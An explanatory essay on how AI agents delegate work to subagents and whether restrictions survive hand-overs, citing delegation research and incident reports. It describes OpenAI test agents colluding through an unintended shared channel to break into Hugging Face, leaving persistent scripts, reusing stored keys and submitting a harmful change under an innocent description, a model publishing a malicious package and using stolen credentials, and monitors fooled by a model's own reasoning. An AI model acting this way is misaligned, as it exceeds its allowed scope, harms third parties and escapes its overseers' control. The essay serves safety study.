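For the first two tasks, nearly all the improvement came from letting the model explore the text with code. Calls mattered for the last two, where the answer depends on understanding almost every line, because code without calls could only look for keywords. Delegation wasn't expensive here. On the pairs, the version with up to three levels averaged $0.39 per question, compared with $0.69 for the version without calls.

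Calling models in this way didn't always help. Another model, Qwen3-Coder, scored 66 on the questions about code without calls, but 56, 54 and 44 when Zhang and colleagues allowed one, two and three levels of calls. They attribute the drop to its frequent syntax errors, which recur at every extra level. On a test of long chains of reasoning, GPT-5.2's overall score rose from 38.7 to 50.6 when it could call models, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0 to 5.6. Hints about how to divide the problems raised the overall score to 65.6 and reversed the drop in mathematics.

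Training makes models better at handing off work. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate 1,000 filtered records of a much larger model working this way, and its scores on four unrelated tasks rose by a median of 28%. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) also studies models that learn to call themselves. Each copy sees only its own subproblem and returns only its answer.

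Whether any of this counts as building agents depends on what the call starts. A single call to GPT-5-mini that returns an answer isn't an agent by the definition used here, because it doesn't choose actions over time. A call that starts another coding loop is closer to one. Sanchez notes that Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that their systems aren't agents. They warn that the cost of the calls could grow very quickly, and that researchers have barely begun to work out how to safeguard them.

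### Training a model to delegate

Reinforcement learning gives the most direct test of whether optimising for results leads to delegation. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI describes giving its model tools to create subagents and assign them work, then training only the orchestrator. Moonshot kept the subagents fixed as earlier versions of the model, because a wrong final answer doesn't show which agent made the mistake.

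Rewarding good results wasn't enough. The orchestrator tended to settle into doing everything itself, which the engineers call "serial collapse". As Turner pointed out, training can't reward a method that a system doesn't try, so the engineers added two bonuses:

reward = w₁ × (launching subagents) + w₂ × (subagents finishing their work) + (quality of the result).

The bonus for finishing was needed because a model could earn the bonus for launching by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do. The engineers gradually reduced both weights, w₁ and w₂, to zero, so that by the end of training only the result counted. The average number of subagents running at once still rose during training.

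This is fairly good evidence that delegation helped, but the engineers had set up the training so that it would. They wrote problems too large for a single agent to finish within its limits, without telling the model to split them up. They also measured effort in "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each group. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch ten subagents that work for 20 steps each, the total is 21, though the system has taken 201. If a lone agent did the same 200 steps of work, all 200 would count. Extra subagents therefore use no more of the limit as long as they run side by side. If the score had counted total computing instead, the orchestrator would have had much less reason to launch them.

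On a test of broad web searches, the trained system scored 79.0, compared with 72.8 for a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times faster. On BrowseComp, Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K2.5* lists 60.6 for a single agent, 74.9 for a single agent that cleared out its old context as it went, and 78.4 for the group. Better handling of memory was therefore enough to get 14.3 of the group's 17.8-point gain over the basic single agent.

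### How common delegation had become

By 2026, delegation was a standard feature of commercial agents. Moonshot announced that Kimi K2.5 could use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls, in a trial version for paying users. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey from May, gives Moonshot's figures for the next version, K2.6, as up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. It also lists OpenAI's Codex, which can run several programming agents in parallel. K2.5 was the only commercial system in the survey whose developer had publicly described training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning, though other companies may do so without publishing it.

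These numbers are upper limits from companies with something to sell, and they don't show how many subagents an ordinary task uses. Some people who build agents find little use for subagents. In *Building an internal agent*, an engineer reports that he kept expecting to need them at his company but always found a more natural solution. He added them anyway, partly out of interest, and found that they weren't particularly important to the company's work. They became very useful only later, when he wanted ordinary programs to hand one specific decision to a model and then take back control.

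### What separates a subagent from an independent agent

The research program in the medical example would run for years after the planner had finished. Willison's subagents ran for less than two minutes, reported to an orchestrator that was still in charge, and stopped. They existed because Anthropic had built a tool for launching them. Subagents that stop as soon as they report provide all the advantages that researchers have measured, such as reading many documents at once and starting with an empty memory, so those advantages don't give a planner any reason to prefer an agent that keeps running.

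Most of the experiments also compare several agents with one, while the disputed claim compares plans that contain an agent with plans that don't. The result closest to the second comparison is the jump from 0 to 88 when Zhang and colleagues let GPT-5 explore 1,000 documents with code, choosing each search after seeing the last result. That shows how much a system can gain by acting in a loop. But GPT-5 alone failed because the documents didn't fit in its context window, and a fixed program that fed it one document at a time might have done fairly well too.

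The evidence indicates that handing work to subagents raises performance on some tasks, mainly ones that split into independent parts or involve too much text for one model. It also shows that training can make a model delegate more when the score rewards delegation. It doesn't show that the optimal plan for a hard goal would launch an independent agent, because no one gave these systems that choice.

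Some developers are working on longer-running agents. Sanchez describes a "loop" that receives a goal instead of a plan and works out what to delegate. It can go idle, wake up when a colleague replies or a test fails, and carry on after a restart. It can write new tools for itself, but can't use them until its next run. He calls these pieces experimental. Making the loop wait for new tools saves money, he says, because model providers charge less for text they have already processed, and an agent that changed its own tools every few turns would keep losing that discount.

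## Whether instructions and limits survive the hand-over in practice

A long-running loop like the one Sanchez describes would delegate a lot of work that no person had reviewed, so it matters whether the limits on an orchestrator also bind the agents and programs it creates. In theory, a planner that wants nothing has no reason to pass its limits on. In existing products, a limit can reach a subagent in three ways. The orchestrator can write it into the subagent's prompt. The software that launches the subagent can enforce it by withholding tools, files or network access, regardless of the prompt. The limit can also come from the language model itself, if training has made the model less likely to do certain things.

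Limits on a subagent can come from its prompt, from software or from training, and each can fail. An orchestrator may leave a restriction out of the prompt or word it badly. Software blocks only the routes its designers thought of, so a subagent that can't send email may still be able to run a program that can. A subagent that runs on a different model may not share the orchestrator's trained reluctance to take certain actions.

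### A restriction that goes missing

Suppose a hospital researcher asks an AI agent to summarise the results of 40 patient files, and adds that no patient data may leave the hospital's computers. The agent splits up the work and writes to a subagent: "Extract the dose and the outcome from these scanned files and return a table. Some scans are hard to read, so use whatever tool works best." The subagent finds a free website that converts scans into text and uploads the files.

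Neither agent ignored an instruction, since the orchestrator uploaded nothing and the subagent never saw the rule. The orchestrator could easily leave the rule out of its message to the subagent, because the rule applied to the whole job and the message covered one step. Either of the other two channels might have prevented the upload. The software could have denied the subagent internet access, or the model might have been wary of sending medical records to a stranger's website.

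Small chances of omitting a restriction add up over many hand-overs. If an orchestrator includes a restriction 95% of the time, and each subagent that delegates further does the same, the restriction reaches the third level 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time and the tenth level about 60% of the time. If the orchestrator writes separate messages to 100 subagents, about five of them will lack the restriction, and the chance that all 100 have it is about 0.6%. If it sends them all the same message, there is a 95% chance that they all have the restriction and a 5% chance that none do.

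### Messages as the only link

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that if an orchestrator splits a task badly, the mistake affects all the agents that receive subtasks, because they generally can't see the whole task. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system for building personal AI agents, traces this weakness to the use of ordinary language to describe subtasks. Ordinary language is flexible and easy for people to read, but the subagent then depends on the orchestrator to specify the task correctly. The alternative is a typed contract, a form with fixed fields that software can check.

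A typed contract could have a field for the user's restrictions, which the software would copy word for word into every subagent's prompt. That would have helped the hospital, but it wouldn't help with a restriction that makes sense only in context, such as "don't touch the second file", because a subagent that receives three files in a different order can't tell which one the user meant.

*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) studies what happens to harmful requests when one agent can pass them to another. A principal agent receives a task and can refuse it, do it alone, forward it unchanged or forward a reworded version, perhaps without the sensitive context. The subordinate agent sees only the forwarded message, not the original task or the principal's reasoning. In some tests it can act on outside systems as well as write text. The paper concludes that multi-agent structures amplify safety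 risks. But the principal usually works under pressure, such as a deadline, which might by itself lead an agent to cut corners. A comparison with an agent that gets the task directly therefore has to account for the effects of both pressure and delegation.

The design also shows why a cautious subordinate may not be enough: it can refuse only what looks harmful in the message it receives, and a request to convert 40 scans into text looks harmless.

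Ordinary information gets lost in these messages too. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten et al., 2026) compared several ways of delegating search questions, some of which concerned events after the orchestrator's training data ended. Delegating didn't consistently improve accuracy. It could make accuracy much worse than when the same model used the tools directly, on questions the orchestrator couldn't answer from its own knowledge. The study measured accuracy rather than whether agents followed rules, but rules have to be passed on in the same kind of message.

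### Taking over another agent's record

One remedy is to give the new agent everything, including the user's words and a full record of the work so far. Researchers have tested a risk of this approach in a simulated stock market.

The first experiments involved agents working alone. *Technical Report* (2025) studied *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective. All the agents drifted when other messages pushed them towards a competing goal, and they drifted more after working longer on an intermediate goal. Stating the original goal in strong terms reduced the drift significantly, though the amount varied a lot between models.

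*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the test with newer models, which mostly kept to their goal even under pressure. But when the experimenters started the same models from records in which a weaker agent had already drifted, the models often continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. How well a model ranked instructions by authority in other tests poorly predicted whether it would resist.

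An agent that starts with an empty memory may never learn of a restriction, and one that inherits the full record may copy its predecessor's lapses. A designer could pass on the user's original instructions without the record, but the new agent would then have to repeat some of the work.

### What software can withhold

Limits enforced by software don't depend on how instructions are worded. *MS-Eval* (2026), which tests delegation in working scenarios, reports that a subagent in systems such as Claude Code and Codex may use only a short list of tools, so it can have fewer powers than the orchestrator. In the hospital example, a subagent without internet access couldn't have uploaded anything.

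But the subagent's report goes back to an orchestrator with more powers. If the report recommends converting the scans on an outside website, the orchestrator may do it, particularly if its long record of work has led it to give the researcher's rule less weight. The permission list also covers only the tools that the software provides, not a password that an agent finds in a file or a service that several agents share.

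### Traits that pass through training

When an orchestrator launches a copy of its own model, the copy has the same trained habits, good and bad. A cheaper model, such as the one Claude Code launches for its Explore subagent, may have different habits. One model could also pass a trait to another by producing the data the other is trained on.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the method. The experimenters prompt a "teacher" model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and have it produce unrelated material that never mentions cats, such as continuations of a list of numbers. They then train a "student" model on this material, and the student sometimes develops the same trait. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a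 small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The trait passed from teacher to student only when both started from the same underlying model or closely matched ones. So a planner that trained its successor on its own output might pass on traits that nobody could see in the data, but probably not if the successor were built on an unrelated model. The 2026 paper's title also attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute training method that adjusts a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If that is right, other kinds of training may not produce the effect.

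The subliminal learning experiments show that an instruction in one model's prompt can become a lasting trait of another model that never receives the instruction. The effect requires training, so it doesn't apply to a subagent that only receives a prompt. The experiments also don't give designers a way to hand down limits, because a liking for cats is not much like a habit of obeying shutdown commands.

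### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must retrieve hidden text, the "flag", by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. The main sources are a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

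OpenAI had set two limits. It told each agent to use only the intended flaw, saying any other approach would fail, and it meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. But the agents all installed software through one shared service, and some discovered that they could leave notes for each other there. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the service this way, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

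Most of the agents on the board seem to have been stuck. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to explore its surroundings and end up on the board. That fits the argument about planners, which implies that the hardest tasks will cause the most trouble.

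The group grew by recruiting existing agents rather than launching new ones. METR concludes that all or nearly all of the attackers began as test runs that OpenAI started. OpenAI's models can launch a few subagents with an official tool, but OpenAI describes this case as agents with separate tasks collaborating through a channel that nobody had intended them to use.

One agent did hand its work to another, though. The agent that had started the board was working on a task it had judged impossible. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived and asked for its notes. The first agent sent them, and the second began organising hundreds of other agents. METR estimates that the second agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some recipients passed on parts of their work. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had received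 work that could be traced to this agent.

The handed-over notes passed on a mistaken warning that the scorer would check how an agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, and the agents had already worked out how to calculate the flags, so they could have passed by submitting them. Instead they spent days looking for ways to get past the check they expected. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

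Every agent had received the restriction from OpenAI. The agents discussed it at length but treated it as an obstacle to getting a passing score. METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway because they expected it to help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. This is a different failure from the hospital example, and copying the user's restrictions into every prompt would not have fixed it.

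Messages from other agents also changed what some agents were trying to do. The organising agent appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that might ruin their own tasks but would inform the group. Several did so and crashed. Others held back, including one that had proposed leaving behind a small script to report on the scorer. It deleted its own version minutes before submitting because the risk to its task seemed too high.

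The group developed its own rules, such as a right of veto and a "hold" that asked others to leave something alone. Agents often respected these rules, though one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step. Another agent applied the group's rules in place of OpenAI's when it found new credentials, reasoning that it was free to see what they opened because the board had placed no hold on them.

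### What the agents left behind

Some of the scripts that agents wrote to report on the scorer worked as intended. Each waited until the agent that wrote it had submitted an answer and stopped, then sent a message to the board. These agents were therefore still contributing, in a small way, to the group's project after their runs had ended. OpenAI also describes a control program that an agent installed on Hugging Face's servers. The program checked for new commands every few seconds, ran them and returned the results.

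Neither program was an agent in the sense used here, since the script only reported an event and the control program only ran commands that agents had chosen. The agents' access lasted longer than the runs in which they gained it. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found keys and code that earlier agents had stored, and used them to regain administrator access to the shared service. These agents ran on a different internal model with different final training. During the response, OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts and shut down six containers (isolated environments for running programs) that models had created.

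The model's tendency to leave messages for other agents also persisted after OpenAI deleted the messages themselves. On 6 July, OpenAI wiped a message board that agents had built before the main one, and two days later agents were leaving notes again by a different method. METR found that the agent that started the main board didn't know of any earlier one. OpenAI explains that it had trained the research model behind most of the attack while agents could use the earlier board. Its review of training records found that agents had occasionally improvised such channels and that training had then reinforced the habit. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of training with the official collaboration tool, where working with other agents is useful.

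After the incident, OpenAI also measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task, first with the short prompts it uses in research and then with the prompt and surrounding software of its Codex product. In preliminary experiments, the switch could cut the rate by more than 99%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the software. If the prompt caused much of the drop, delegation could undo it, because a subagent has its own specialised prompt.

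### A package on other people's computers

Another case came to light that month, when Anthropic checked its own tests for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a flag from a fictional company. Anthropic didn't limit where the model could look, and told it in the prompt that it had no internet access. But the internet was available because of a misunderstanding with the firm that built the test.

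The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, expecting the fictional company to install it. PyPI removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 outside systems. One belonged to a security company that the model hadn't known existed. The package sent that company's credentials back to the model, which used them to get into the company's systems.

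No agent launched another here. Anthropic says in a later assessment that a single copy of Claude was involved and that it never tried to coordinate with others. The package made no plans, and Claude was still running when it spread. But Claude had no control over who installed the package, and anyone who did would have run its code even if Claude had stopped. Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security firms that deliberately install new packages to inspect them, which would make the harm smaller than the number suggests.

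Anthropic used the record of this run to test how long a restriction remains effective. Researchers restarted the model from points near its harmful actions and inserted a message that only the systems named in its task were in scope. They varied the number of turns between the message and the point of action.

| Turns since the reminder | Share of replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
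| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The model was already on a harmful course in these replays, so the figures probably overstate how quickly a rule would lose its effect in ordinary work. Still, the restriction lost more than half its effect within three turns, without any hand-over. An agent working for months on instructions from its first day would have many more chances to drift from them, which is a reason for software to repeat the important limits as well as enforce them.

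In a simulated version of this test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

### Reviewers that read the record

Developers increasingly use AI systems to check other agents' actions, and these reviewers also inherit a record they did not write. In July, Anthropic thought its models had mostly believed they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on what Mythos 5 wrote about its own beliefs. When researchers showed individual results from the run to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so for only about 1% of them.

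The same reasoning misled one of Anthropic's new monitors, which checks a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness. Because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, the monitor accepted this and judged that there was no real harm. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

METR had similar trouble. It had six days to review about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These reviewing agents, which often managed large trees of subagents, tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the reviewer failed to make clear that this was malicious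 and deceptive. A second reviewer, asked to check the first, suggested that the first might have overstated the seriousness of what the agent did.
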